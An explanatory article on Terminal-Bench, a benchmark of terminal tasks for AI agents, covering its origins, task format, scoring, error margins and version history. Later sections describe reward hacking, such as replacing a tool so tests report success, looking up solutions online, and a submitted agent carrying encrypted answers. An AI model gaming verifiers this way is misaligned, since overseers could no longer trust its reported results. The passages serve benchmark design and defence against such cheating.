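# Terminal-Bench: a benchmark for AI agents that work in a computer terminal

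## What Terminal-Bench is and how it began

Terminal-Bench is an open benchmark that gives AI agents practical computer tasks and automatically checks whether they completed each one. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computer science research, launched it on May 19, 2025. AI companies now report Terminal-Bench scores when they announce new models. Every task takes place in a terminal, a text interface in which the user types commands and reads the computer's replies. Software developers and system administrators do much of their work this way.

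A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs an agent program, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. The model and the agent program together make an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known agent programs. The choice of program can change how well the same model does, so a Terminal-Bench score applies to a particular pairing of model and program, according to *Terminal-Bench*, a guide to the test by the research group Epoch AI.

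Running an agent on a real machine is risky, so each job gets its own container, an isolated simulated computer that software builds from a written recipe and can delete afterwards. In one of the easier jobs from the first release, the agent has to work out from the manual how to use an unfamiliar encryption tool. In the run that the Terminal-Bench team described at launch, the agent opened the tool's built-in help, learned the commands and finished the job.

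### Typing instead of clicking

In 2024, most people who wanted a language model to operate a computer had it use the graphical interface. A model that could interpret images looked at the desktop, moved the cursor and clicked on menus to do tasks such as booking a flight or setting up a rented server. Mike Merrill, one of the two leaders of Terminal-Bench, described these systems in Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, an interview from November 2025. He said they made for flashy demonstrations but failed in actual use, because they lost track of long tasks and clicked imprecisely. Language models had been good at writing code for years, however, and Merrill and Ludwig Schmidt, his supervisor at Stanford, concluded that a model would control a computer better through text.

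People who don't program tend to underestimate how much can be done on a computer through the terminal. Alex Shaw, the project's other leader, gave an example in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #1* (2026). To shop for groceries, he would normally pick recipes in an app, build a list there and export it to Apple's Reminders. When he gave the task to Claude Code, it found the app's database file, read the recipes, wrote the list and sent it to Reminders with Apple's scripting tools. Shaw pointed out that terminals came before graphical interfaces, so most of what people now do by clicking used to have a text equivalent, and usually still does.

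In its launch announcement, the Terminal-Bench team gave further reasons for focusing on the terminal. Terminal commands offer fine control and are mostly well documented, and a terminal runs easily inside a container, where mistakes do no harm. Popular agents such as Cursor, Devin and OpenHands were already using terminals, so there was already an audience for a test of that skill.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from a test of graphical computer use, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026, in a category where models can't use code as a shortcut. Agents therefore need the terminal less as a way around poor mouse control than they did when Merrill and Schmidt first discussed it. The other reasons hold up better, since none of them depends on models being bad with a mouse. When the Terminal-Bench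 team restated its founding thesis for version 3.0, it mentioned only that code and the command line are powerful tools for agents.

### From bug reports to any job

Shaw came to the idea through a prize competition sponsored by Andy Konwinski, who had co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity before he founded Laude. In May 2024, Konwinski (2024) complained in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* that the standard tests rewarded small gains at things AI already did very well, such as recalling facts. He preferred tests that the best systems failed. His favorite was SWE-bench, on which the leading system then solved 12.5% of the problems, and he wondered whether anyone could build something like it for health care, finance or the work of a personal assistant. Later that month he released a small tool that lets a model view a terminal's screen as text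 and type into it. Konwinski (2024) said in *introducing headless terminal* that he had needed the tool for his own coding agents.

SWE-bench draws its problems from GitHub, the site where programmers keep and discuss open-source code. Each problem is a report of a bug or other issue that someone later resolved with a fix that came with new tests. The model receives the report and tries to repair the code, and the benchmark then runs those tests on the result. Because the problems and fixes are public, a model may have seen the answers in training, a flaw known as contamination.

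In December 2024, Konwinski offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to pass 90% on a version without that flaw (*konwinski prize*, 2024). The flaw would be avoided by writing the test only after contestants had submitted their models, according to Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*. The first round had drawn 616 teams when entries closed (Konwinski, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025). The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*, and the $1 million prize remained unclaimed.

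Shaw spent his first three months at Laude building this competition, which gave him a long time to study how SWE-bench worked. He came to think that the procedure didn't need GitHub, Python or an existing fix. He told Snorkel AI that a written instruction, a container and a test script should be enough. A container is in effect a whole computer, so in theory almost any job that a person can do on a computer would fit the format.

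The need for a test script limits which tasks suit the benchmark. A script can easily check whether a file decrypts correctly, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an email was tactful, so the format favors work with a checkable result. Shaw told Snorkel AI that verification is often the hardest part of creating a task.

Unlike the prize, Terminal-Bench also made its tasks public on the open web, where model developers could read them. At launch, a secret test set was only a future plan. From its first day, the benchmark was therefore at risk of the contamination that Konwinski had offered a million dollars to avoid.

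### The founders and their first users

Personal connections brought the two lines of thought together. Merrill was a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidt's group, and Vals AI and alphaXiv's *AI Evals w/ Mike Merrill* (2025) still listed him as one in October 2025. He and Schmidt knew people who could put them in touch with Konwinski, who introduced them to Shaw. Shaw had come to Laude from Google, where he worked on advertising recommendations and on experiments that measure whether advertisements work, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Shaw*. The Terminal-Bench list of contributors names Merrill and Shaw as co-leads and Konwinski and Schmidt as advisors. "Advisors" may understate their role, since Shaw credits them with much of the early thinking about the terminal. Schmidt has since also joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the benchmark ranks. *Data for training and evaluating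 agents* (Schmidt, 2026), for a talk in May 2026, lists him as an assistant professor at Stanford and a member of the technical staff at Anthropic.

Laude contributed mainly an attitude to research. Konwinski had seen Spark, a data-processing system from his time as a doctoral student at Berkeley, grow into Databricks. From this, Konwinski (2025) concluded in *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* that breakthrough ideas matter only if researchers ship them. He pledged $100 million to the institute on that principle and counted Terminal-Bench as the first of its "Slingshots", early projects that receive quick grants and practical help. Shaw calls the approach impact research, meaning research that does not stop at the paper. He told Snorkel AI that as a master's student he had built software for having language models answer opinion surveys but never released it, because he thought his job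 was to publish. With Terminal-Bench, making something people would use came before writing a paper.

Merrill and Shaw assumed that nobody would take a benchmark seriously unless it had many tasks, but Konwinski thought 20 would be enough for a release. Shaw remembers their reaction as "no, that's crazy". Konwinski replied that the bigger question was whether developers would be able to adopt the benchmark at all, and he sent Merrill and Shaw out to ask.

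The team spoke to the developers of several agents, including OpenHands and Manus. All of them wanted to know how to test their own agent, with the tools it already had, rather than to get more tasks. At that point nobody could install an agent inside a task's container, so the team changed the software to allow it. The change sacrificed some realism, because an installed agent needs a fairly standard Linux system and must be able to reach its language model over the internet. The need for internet access rules out, for instance, a task in which the agent has to repair a broken connection. Shaw thought this tradeoff was critical to the benchmark's adoption.

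Konwinski was right about what users cared about, but the team never accepted the number of tasks he suggested and launched Terminal-Bench with four times as many.

### Finding people to write tasks

At first Merrill and Shaw wrote the tasks themselves, but they soon saw that two people could not produce enough good ones. Schmidt, like many professors, was receiving one or two emails a day from students who wanted to work with him. Merrill began calling these students, for a time two or three a day for half an hour each. He offered co-authorship of the eventual paper to anyone who contributed three tasks, and the team's thanks to anyone who contributed fewer. The students could write tasks without waiting for one another.

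Other contributors came through mailing lists, social media and the chat servers of related projects. One volunteer posted a video about the offer of co-authorship on the Chinese platform RedNote, and the project gained about 200 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, almost overnight. Established researchers also wrote tasks, and Shaw singled out Nicholas Carlini, who contributed many early on. Shaw told Snorkel AI that the best tasks come from experts who can recreate a hard problem from their own careers.

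By November 2025, the project had about 1,000 stars and 100 contributors, of whom perhaps five were active, according to Merrill. He considered this normal for an open-source project, where very few of the people who take a look ever do serious work. He also called community building the hardest and most rewarding part of the job, and the part he would be least excited to repeat. It seems that a large, changing group could write tasks but only a handful of people were around to maintain them, which matters for the tasks' quality. Offering co-authorship for a fixed number of tasks encouraged people to write them, but Shaw found reviewing someone else's task much more painful than writing one.

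### The launch

Terminal-Bench's code repository dates from January 17, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *laude-institute/terminal-bench*, and the benchmark was released four months later, on May 19, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Konwinski claimed that it went "from idea to industry-standard benchmark" in 126 days. Counted from the day the repository opened, that period ends on May 23, when the team announced that Anthropic had featured the benchmark in its Claude 4 release. This was only four days after Terminal-Bench's own release, a short time in which to become a standard, even if it became one later.

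The first release contained 80 tasks, written and checked by people, that covered scientific computing, network configuration, games, data analysis, cybersecurity flaws and API calls. The Terminal-Bench team promised several hundred more over the following weeks and months, but in late July Fernandez (2025), in *Terminal-Bench*, put the total at only approximately 100.

In the announcement, the team wrote that agents in the terminal still struggled to chain several actions together, reason over long stretches of text, act independently within their limits, and carry out sensitive tasks safely without human supervision. Two of the published examples show failures involving Terminus, a deliberately simple agent program that the team had written. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) reports that it trailed only Claude Code at release.

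In one of them, Terminus, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from its source code. It installed a text editor called nano, could not use it properly, and gave up, though it could have started again with a different tool. In the other, a routine laboratory analysis, the agent had to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of light intensity. The data file gave wavelengths where scientists normally use wavenumbers, but the agent still looked for the peaks at the wavenumber positions. The fitting procedure ran without errors but returned nonsense, including negative heights for the peaks. The agent said it was checking whether the results made sense, but it missed the problem.

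These are failures of persistence and self-checking, and neither involves a sensitive action. But the team also hoped the benchmark would be useful for safety. In the Terminal-Bench post on Terminus, Merrill and Shaw wrote that they had designed both the agent and the benchmark to signal when people could trust such agents outside a sealed container. An automatic check of the container at the end of a job is limited evidence for that, because it can establish that the kernel was built but not what else the agent did along the way.

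## How a task is run and scored

A Terminal-Bench task is a folder of files. Harbor's *Overview*, a manual page for the software that has run the benchmark since version 2.0, gives the current layout:

- an instruction, written in ordinary language, that tells the agent what to produce
- a container recipe, usually a list of build steps for the program Docker, with any data the task needs
- a reference solution, which is a script that does the job correctly
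- a verifier, which is a script that tests the result
- a settings file with the time limits and the processors, memory and storage that the container gets

The agent gets the instruction and the container, but not the reference solution or the verifier. To check the task, its author can run the reference solution in place of an agent and then run the verifier on the result. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the task.

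A trial begins when the evaluation harness builds the container, starts it and passes the instruction to the agent. The agent types commands, reads what comes back and carries on until it decides that it has finished or its time runs out. The harness keeps a log of the steps. It then copies the verifier's files into the container and runs them. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the test script has to write a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The harness reads the number and shuts the container down. (Since version 3.0, the verifier has had a container of its own.)

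The original format kept all of a task's files together, and task authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container, where an agent could have read them. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists this among the mistakes that the newer layout prevents. Harbor accepts scores between 0 and 1, but the usual script writes a 1 only if every test passes, so an agent that completes most of a task but fails one test gets no credit.

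### The Raman task, step by step

In the failed laboratory analysis from the launch announcement, for example, the instruction gave the agent a measurement of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and asked it to fit two peaks known as G and 2D. The agent had to save each peak's center, width, height and background level in a file called results.json, with a prescribed layout that lets a short script find the eight numbers and compare them with the right ones. Epoch AI's guide *Terminal-Bench* reproduces the instruction.

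The G peak of graphene lies near a wavenumber of 1,580 waves per centimeter, and the 2D peak near 2,700. The instruction didn't mention that the file was in nanometers, so the agent had to notice the unit and convert the data to wavenumbers before fitting the peaks.

Terminus missed the unit, so it looked in the wrong parts of the data. No error message appeared because curve-fitting software will return its best numbers for almost any stretch of data. The only warnings were the negative heights in the results, which describe dips rather than peaks, and the extremely large widths.

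The verifier's score doesn't depend on what an agent says about its own work, such as the sanity check that Terminus announced. An agent gets no partial credit for understanding the request and choosing a sensible method if it then misses a unit. It scores 0, the same as the agent that gave up on building the Linux kernel, although the two failures have little in common. Someone has to read the log to find out why an agent failed.

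### Where the agent program runs

Most developers have the harness install their agent program inside the task's container, an option the team added after talking to prospective users. Merrill told Snorkel AI that any agent that runs on a computer can take part this way, without special code to connect it to the container. As already described, the container must be a fairly standard Linux system with a working internet connection. Even then, an installed program can run into problems if the container has little memory or an outdated version of Python.

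The Terminal-Bench launch announcement described two alternatives. An agent program written in Python could run outside the container and send commands into it, which suited tasks with broken networks or old software. An agent could also connect through MCP, a standard way of giving language models access to tools, but then it could use only the tools Terminal-Bench provided.

Terminus runs outside the task's container. Merrill and Shaw wrote it because they thought commercial agent programs were poorly suited to scientific measurement. For good security reasons, some of these programs stopped to ask the user for permission or refused certain commands. Claude Code worked only with Anthropic's models at the time, and the Terminal-Bench post on Terminus pointed out that companies may design such programs around the strengths and weaknesses of their own models. If two models are tested in different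 programs, a difference in their scores could come from the models or the programs.

Terminus accepts almost any model and gives each one the same single tool, tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open so that other software can type into it and read the screen. The model works by sending keystrokes, while other agent programs have separate tools for editing or downloading files. It can write a file with one command, or open a text editor and type, scroll, or pick from a menu with the arrow keys. It acts without approval, which would be reckless on a real computer but is acceptable in a container.

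Terminus gives every model the same tool, which is fair in one sense, but some models may be better than others at working through keystrokes.

### Why the clock decides

An agent can get stuck in a loop, so Terminal-Bench's harness stops each trial after a time limit. Merrill said that an easy task might get a couple of minutes and a very hard one several hours.

He acknowledged that under a time limit, a slow model provider or a slow computer means the agent gets less done and is more likely to run out of time. A limit on turns, the rounds of command and reply, would avoid this. But the harness has no general way to count turns inside somebody else's agent program, and it isn't clear what counts as a turn. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent's work could count as many turns or as none. A limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write,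 would require developers to add code to every agent program to report the count during the trial, whereas a time limit requires nothing from them.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times depend on how busy the servers are. The company had not formally measured the effect.

A time limit also favors agents that work in parallel, because it limits elapsed time but not the extra tokens they use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on version 2.1, and 91.9% in a setting that coordinates four agents by default.

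In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it at the top of the leaderboard. The company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, left two unchanged and shortened three. The Terminal-Bench team compared this to giving a student more time in an exam. It withdrew the score, clarified in its documentation that entrants must keep the prescribed limits, and wrote a checklist for approving submissions.

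The team believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. By the next day the company had resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 was first again. That result is only weak evidence that the extra time hadn't mattered much. The team later removed OB-1 from the leaderboard because OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*.

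Time limits matter less in newer versions. Since version 3.0, agents have been told how long they have, and version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, a limit that leading models rarely or never reach. Slow connections should therefore have little effect on them. But such a high limit also does little to equalize how much work the models do. In the announcement of version 4.0, Ryan Marten noted that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and still sometimes ran out of time, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

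### Harbor

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so running each five times takes 330 trials. If every trial used its full eight-hour limit and the trials ran one after another, the evaluation would take 110 days.

The original harness could run trials in parallel, but in practice only on one machine. Merrill described renting a server with 128 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory to run 32 containers at a time. Harbor, which the team released with version 2.0 on November 7, 2025, runs the containers through cloud companies such as Daytona, E2B and Modal, potentially thousands at once. All 330 trials can finish in little more than eight hours if the model's provider accepts that many simultaneous requests. Shaw conceded that Harbor can be no more reliable than the cloud company running the containers.

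Besides speed, agent developers had told the team that they wanted to improve their agents in the containers, not just test them (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). One user had already trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on artificially generated tasks in the Terminal-Bench format. Others had written their own tasks and ran them to check each new version of their agent before releasing it.

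Shaw came to see these as the same activity, since each needs a container, an attempt and a number at the end. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful kinds of behavior more likely. The verifier's 1 or 0 can serve directly as the reward. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the TRL software library for training language models starts a Harbor task, lets the model work, runs the verifier once and uses the result as the reward.

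This convenience also puts the benchmark at risk, because developers can train on its public tasks as easily as on any others. The task files contain a marker string so that developers can keep them out of training data, but compliance is voluntary. A loophole in a verifier also does more harm in training, where it rewards the model for cheating, than in testing, where it spoils one result.

### Calculating the score

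The headline score is the resolution rate, the share of trials that pass. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a guide with a copy of the leaderboard, gives Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code a score of 64.8%. With 330 trials, that corresponds to 214 passes:

214 ÷ 330 = 64.8%

Each trial is worth 0.3 points, so an agent that goes from failing all five trials of a task to passing all five gains 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 61.8%, passing ten fewer trials than Opus 5.5, the equivalent of two tasks.

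The percentage doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent could reach about 65% by always solving 43 of the tasks and never solving the other 23, while another could reach it by solving every task about two times in three. The first agent would be much easier to rely on, at least for anyone who knew which tasks it could solve.

### What the margin covers

The leaderboard lists Opus 5.5's score with a margin of ±3.1 points, which Snorkel AI says reflects variation between runs. The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another, so a second set of 330 trials would give a slightly different total.

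The size of the margin points to a 95% interval, the conventional choice. Suppose that every trial were an independent coin toss with a 64.8% chance of success. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, would then be

√(0.648 × 0.352 ÷ 330) = 2.6 points

and a 95% margin would be about twice that, or 5.2 points. Real variation between runs is smaller, because an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, and these contribute little luck. A margin of 3.1 is thus too large to be a single standard error and plausible as a 95% interval.

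It leaves out the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. Another 66 tasks of the same general kind might happen to suit Opus 5.5 better or worse, and repeating the present ones can't reveal by how much. The five trials of a task are not five independent pieces of evidence about an agent's ability. *Terminal-Bench Leaderboard Rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzes 52,104 trials from version 2.0 and finds a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between an agent's attempts at the same task. If ρ stands for that correlation, the 95% margin with five trials per task becomes

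5.2 × √(1 + 4ρ)

If the same correlations hold in version 4.0, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 is between 9 and 11 points, about three times the published one. Running each task 50 times would greatly shrink the published margin but only slightly shrink the wider one. Adding tasks would shrink the wider margin far more. Even the wider margin is based on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample of some larger body of work, but the team picks them for difficulty and quality.

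The ±3.1 margin covers how much the score might change if the same test were repeated, while the wider margin applies to predicting how the agent would do on other terminal work. A comparison between two agents is less uncertain than the wider margin suggests, because both face the same tasks and some of the luck cancels out. Even so, the LessWrong analysis could not reliably separate the agents in 24 of the 25 neighboring pairs in the version 2.0 ranking. Agents further apart were easier to separate, and the analysis separated 77% of all possible pairs.

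Neither margin includes the effect of different equipment. In Anthropic's tests on version 2.0, varying only the container's computing resources changed the score by up to six points.

### One model, several scores

The version 2.1 leaderboard, which has 89 tasks, includes six models that ran both in their own company's agent program and in Terminus 2, the successor to Terminus. The Terminal-Bench figures are:

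| Model | Company's own program | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points lower with Terminus 2 than with Codex CLI. It scores slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 when each model uses its own company's program, but 2.2 points lower when both use Terminus 2. Both gaps are too small to show which model is better, but the choice of program changes which one ranks first. Gemini 3 Pro scores eight points higher with a program other than Google's, so a company's program isn't always the best one for its model.

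The LessWrong post reports larger differences on version 2.0. Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 22 points between two agent programs, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 15 points across four. Gemini 3 Pro's score varied by only four points, compared with eight on version 2.1, so the agent program's effect on a model's score may depend on which programs and tasks are compared.

Published figures for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 also differ depending on who reports them. OpenAI's July 2026 table gives 85.6%, about two points above the official result with Codex CLI. Anthropic's figures are lower, between about 81% and 83%, according to the trade magazine R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), which says that they come from a different agent program, mini-SWE-agent. The magazine also says that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5. That number is doubtful because OpenAI's July table gives 88% for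 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and another table in R&D World (2026) gives 83.4% for GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI.

A score sometimes reflects the work of more than one model. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% in Anthropic's own test, but that safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of the trials and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over.

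## How the tasks are checked, repaired and replaced

The Terminal-Bench team released six versions of the benchmark between May 2025 and November 2026, partly because models kept improving and partly because many tasks were faulty. Faulty tasks are hard to spot from the scores, since a task that agents fail may be impossible or only difficult. The table's entries for versions up to 4.0 come from Snorkel AI's list.

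| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, each checked by hand |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New task set covering more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others repaired, new resource limits |
| 4.1 | November 2026 | 66 | Verifiers repaired |

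### Version 2.0 and its 89 tasks

Several tasks in version 1.0 were impossible, or very hard for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Merrill described them to Snorkel AI shortly before the team replaced them. One asked the agent to download a video from YouTube, which keeps changing its defenses against bots, so a method that worked one day could fail the next. Other tasks had arbitrary pass marks. An agent might train a model that did very well on the data it could check, but fell below the pass mark on the verifier's data through bad luck.

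The team had included a "hello world" task, the traditional beginner's exercise, to help with debugging. Every good model passed it, so it added 1.25 points to each of their scores without helping to distinguish between them. Merrill also thought that some tasks had no practical value.

For version 2.0, Merrill and Shaw went through every task with a checklist and ran many agents on it. This took hours per task, and Shaw called it "excruciating". According to their announcement, they also used language models to help with the checking. They had hoped for 100 tasks but dropped every one that didn't meet their standard, which left 89.

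Merrill was then confident that the highest possible score was close to 100%. On SWE-bench, by contrast, he had seen the best models reach about 85% when nobody could be sure that the remaining problems were fair. A model that fails one of those problems may do so because of a flaw in the test rather than a lack of ability.

### Version 2.1 and the faults that remained

Six months later, the team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, almost a third. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorted the faults into three kinds:

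- In nine tasks, something that the task relied on from the internet had changed since the team built the benchmark. The team had saved fixed copies of the containers, but these couldn't protect against changes elsewhere.
- Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In some cases that approach was the reference solution.
- In the rest, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

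The announcement gives no number for the third kind, but it would be 11 if no task had two faults.

The tasks with the first nine faults may have worked in November, so those faults don't prove that Merrill was wrong then. They are the same kind of problem as the YouTube one, which can affect any task that relies on somebody else's website. The other faults had been there from the start. Merrill had said that every task was possible and gave consistent results, but in at least eight tasks a correct approach sometimes failed. A fault like that is easy to miss, because a solution that usually finishes in time will usually pass a check.

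Many of the corrections came from users. The Chinese company Z.ai, whose models appear on the leaderboard, had produced a corrected version of the benchmark, and its work contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. After the changes, every task had been solved by at least one agent.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes the audit behind version 2.1, whose release Buchanan also led. The audit combined automatic checks with a language model acting as a judge. Across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the agents. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faults had also wasted money, because 28.8% of the tokens that agents used in failed trials of the changed tasks went on work that proved solvable once the tasks were repaired.

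A high rank correlation still allows reversals that matter to particular users. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores on both versions for 14 agents. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2 (62.9%) than in Claude Code (58%). On version 2.1, it did better in Claude Code (70.1%) than in Terminus 2 (63.8%), so anyone who had used the earlier scores to choose between the two agent programs would have chosen the wrong one. A different agent also took first place on version 2.1, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

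Snorkel AI's figures average out to a gain of about 7 points for the seven agents using a company's own program and about 2.5 for the seven using Terminus 2. This is possibly because the companies' programs run inside the container and use some of its memory, so larger limits helped them more than Terminus 2, which works from outside.

### Version 3.0 and the review of new tasks

By mid-2026, many tasks were close to saturation, the point at which leading models pass so often that scores no longer separate them. Running in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 points apart on version 2.1. The team published version 3.0, with new, harder tasks, on July 13, 2026. On that version, the gap between the two models was 12.7 points, and the best agents scored about 34%.

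The team also wanted a wider range of work. The 74 tasks fall into seven domains, which Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. The tasks listed on the Terminal-Bench download page include "medical-claims-processing", "cargo-flight-dispatch", "freecad-impeller" and "music-harmony". Some tasks need a graphics processor or a network of several containers, and contributors must document their professional experience in the field, according to Turing, a company that supported the project.

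These tasks are too large for anyone to judge by reading them. A typical one has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, Ryan Marten, who leads the newer versions, wrote in Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*. The team therefore built a longer review process. A contributor first proposes a task, and a language model and a human reviewer assess the idea. The finished task then goes through automatic checks, trial runs and further human review before the team accepts it. Justin Bauer, a researcher at Snorkel AI and one of the senior reviewers, describes the main steps:

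- Software checks the format of the files and makes sure that the verifier can't fetch anything from the internet during a trial.
- An automated reviewer applies 35 criteria, such as whether someone could work out from the instruction alone what the tests will check.
- The reference solution has to score 1, and an agent that does nothing has to score 0.
- Leading agents attempt the task in the normal way, and reviewers read the logs to see why they failed.
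- Another agent receives explicit orders to cheat. If it passes, the author has to close the loophole.

Each trial run catches a different fault. For example, if a run that does nothing passes, the tests check too little. The normal runs are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail through lack of skill or because the instruction was misleading. Bauer writes that when no agent can solve a task, the usual remedy is to make the instruction and the tests match, without making the task easier.

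Some faulty tasks still passed every check. Bauer examined the hardest tasks in the finished set and found a small number that nobody could solve as written. In some, the verifier checked for a result that didn't match the instruction, while others allowed too little time to carry out the reference solution. He also ran tasks in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed. The team fixed many of the problems before release but left some for version 4.0 or later. Snorkel AI sells datasets that it builds in a similar way, so it has an interest in making careful review look valuable. But Bauer is reporting the failures of a process he took part in, which makes this part of his account easier to believe.

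Ordering agents to cheat exposes only the loopholes that today's agents can find. Marten expects new agents to discover others, and he treats the leaderboard runs as another round of testing. This is also his argument for releasing tasks early. The team labeled version 3.0 an alpha, meaning it was still under development, but invited companies to report scores on it.

### A separate container for the verifier

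Reward hacking means passing the verifier without doing the intended job. In earlier versions, the tests ran in the same container where the agent had worked. An agent with full control of that container could alter the programs the tests used, for example by replacing a tool with one that always reported success.

Since version 3.0, the evaluation harness has saved a copy of the agent's finished files and run the verifier on them in a second container that the agent has never touched. The files can be almost anything, including source code, a database snapshot, a mathematical proof, a design for a machine part, a musical score or the image of an entire computer.

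The saved files also let the team correct a verifier and regrade old work without running the agent again. Previously, these files disappeared with the container at the end of the trial.

A clean container doesn't stop a wrong answer from passing tests that are too weak. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding a solution online, which the Terminal-Bench team had identified as the most common form of reward hacking on version 2.0. Version 3.0 still gives agents open access to the internet, because the team thinks they show their abilities best with all their usual tools. The team instructs agents not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task. In its announcement, it calls this "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures. An instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a separate container, because it works only if the agent obeys.

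### Resource limits

Version 2.0 had a broader problem than insufficient limits, because whoever ran the benchmark decided how strictly to enforce each task's recommended amounts of processing power and memory. Anthropic measured the effect in its infrastructure study, the source of the six-point difference mentioned earlier. The company ran version 2.0 on Google Kubernetes Engine, a cloud service that manages containers, under six settings ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap.

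When the recommended amounts were strictly enforced, 5.8% of trials ended in an infrastructure error (an equipment failure, not a wrong answer). The rate fell to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended amounts and to 0.5% without a cap. But the scores at one and three times the recommended amounts didn't differ reliably. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 40% of the time (p = 0.40). It seems that most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway.

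According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before when they had more than three times the recommended resources. The full six-point gain would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A moderate increase in resources prevented accidents, while a large one made the test easier because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. No limit is obviously correct, because working within a small computer is also a skill, but scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same limit.

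Time limits can have an even larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time for each task closed the gap. They concluded that the agents with Terminus 2 were capable of the work but had run out of time.

For version 4.0, the team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then setting limits high enough not to affect the scores. This led to the flat eight-hour limit. According to the team's Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds the maximum reply length.

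### Removing tasks

In version 4.0, the team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, two provoked refusals, two had solutions on the public internet, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

The team calls a task saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation, including the smaller, cheaper classes, solves it in all five trials. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three classes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and a task stays in the benchmark if Luna fails it even once.

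The strict rule for removing tasks keeps those that separate weak models from strong ones, but it also keeps tasks that every leading model always solves. At the top of the leaderboard, these work like the old "hello world" task, and each adds about 1.5 points to every score. A benchmark can therefore stop separating the best agents long before most of its tasks qualify for removal.

### Version numbers and the cost of repair

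Each part of a version number now tells users what to do with existing results:

- A change in the first number means rerun. The team has changed something that affects the agent's work, such as the instruction, the container, the resource limits or the set of tasks.
- A change in the second number means regrade. Only the verifier is different, so the harness can apply it to the saved files.
- A change in the third number means reuse. The team has made a small change, for example to the documentation, that shouldn't affect scores.

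Version 2.1 predates the rule. It changed instructions and resource limits, so today it would get a new first number.

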